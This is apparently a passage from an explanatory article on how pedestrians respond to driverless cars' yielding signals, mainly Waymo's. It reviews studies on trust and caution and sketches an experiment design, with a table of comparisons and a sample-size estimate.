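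Knowledge about AVs can make pedestrians more or less cautious. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites one study in which people took more risks because they assumed that an AV would always yield, and another in which they were more cautious. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) suggests that people may cross illegally more often if they expect cars to slow down for them automatically. However, it studied what people expected to do and found little earlier research on the question.

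Research on drivers shows how the effects of belief and driving style can be confused. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), drivers in real traffic follow AVs more closely than other cars. The smoothness of AVs' driving might explain this, but another team argued that it depended on trust, because only drivers who believed in the technology followed more closely. Pedestrians' reactions may also differ according to their trust in AVs, and an average would then hide those differences, as it may have done in Delft.

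### What a proper comparison would need

No published comparison of a driverless car's signal switched on and off in ordinary service has come to light. Powell says that Waymo examines real encounters to see how the signal affects people's behaviour, but he gave no figures. The company is in a good position to run the experiment. It could separate the effects with four comparisons, two of which (the empty seat and familiarity) test what people know about the car:

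| Effect | What to vary | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yielding message on or off, at random for each stop | Car, software version and junction |
| Driving style | Earlier or later braking, within safe limits | Signal and city |
| An empty driver's seat | The same car with and without a person at the wheel | Software, signal and junction |
| Familiarity | A new city and one where the service is well established | Software and signal, in the same month |

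Researchers could compare how pedestrians respond to Waymo cars with and without a person at the wheel, because Waymo's California permit covers both. When a trained driver is at the wheel, the computer drives and the driver is ready to take over, so researchers would have to discard encounters in which the driver intervened. The comparison would test the effect of an empty seat but not the full effect of people's beliefs about Waymo, since they would recognise the car either way.

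The main measure of the signal's effect would be how long pedestrians take to step out once the car has stopped and they have reached the kerb. The car's cameras and laser scanners could record this, along with how many people gave up or waved the car on. They should also record how close other vehicles came to the pedestrian, because a shorter wait is no benefit if people have stopped checking the next lane.

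The number of encounters needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold, is about

n = 15.7 σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the waiting times and δ is the difference to be detected. With the Munich figures, a standard deviation of about 1 second and a difference of 0.9 seconds, 20 encounters per group would be enough. Waiting times on a street probably vary more, and the difference may be smaller. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds and a difference of 0.2 seconds, each group needs about 1,570 encounters. If only one Waymo trip in a hundred included a usable encounter, the fleet would supply 4,500 a week. People who cross together influence one another, so each group of pedestrians should count once.

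An outside team couldn't do this on its own, because it doesn't control the signal. It could film the same stop signs before and after Waymo introduced a new message, but an update to the driving software in the meantime would make the comparison unreliable.

A test that switches the signal off could overstate how much time the signal saves in a city where people already know it. In Braunschweig, participants who had learned to expect a pulse seemed to hesitate when the band stayed steady. San Franciscans might likewise wait longer in front of a dark dome than they did before 2023. In a city where Waymo has just arrived, the same test would measure how well people understand the rectangles the first time they see them.
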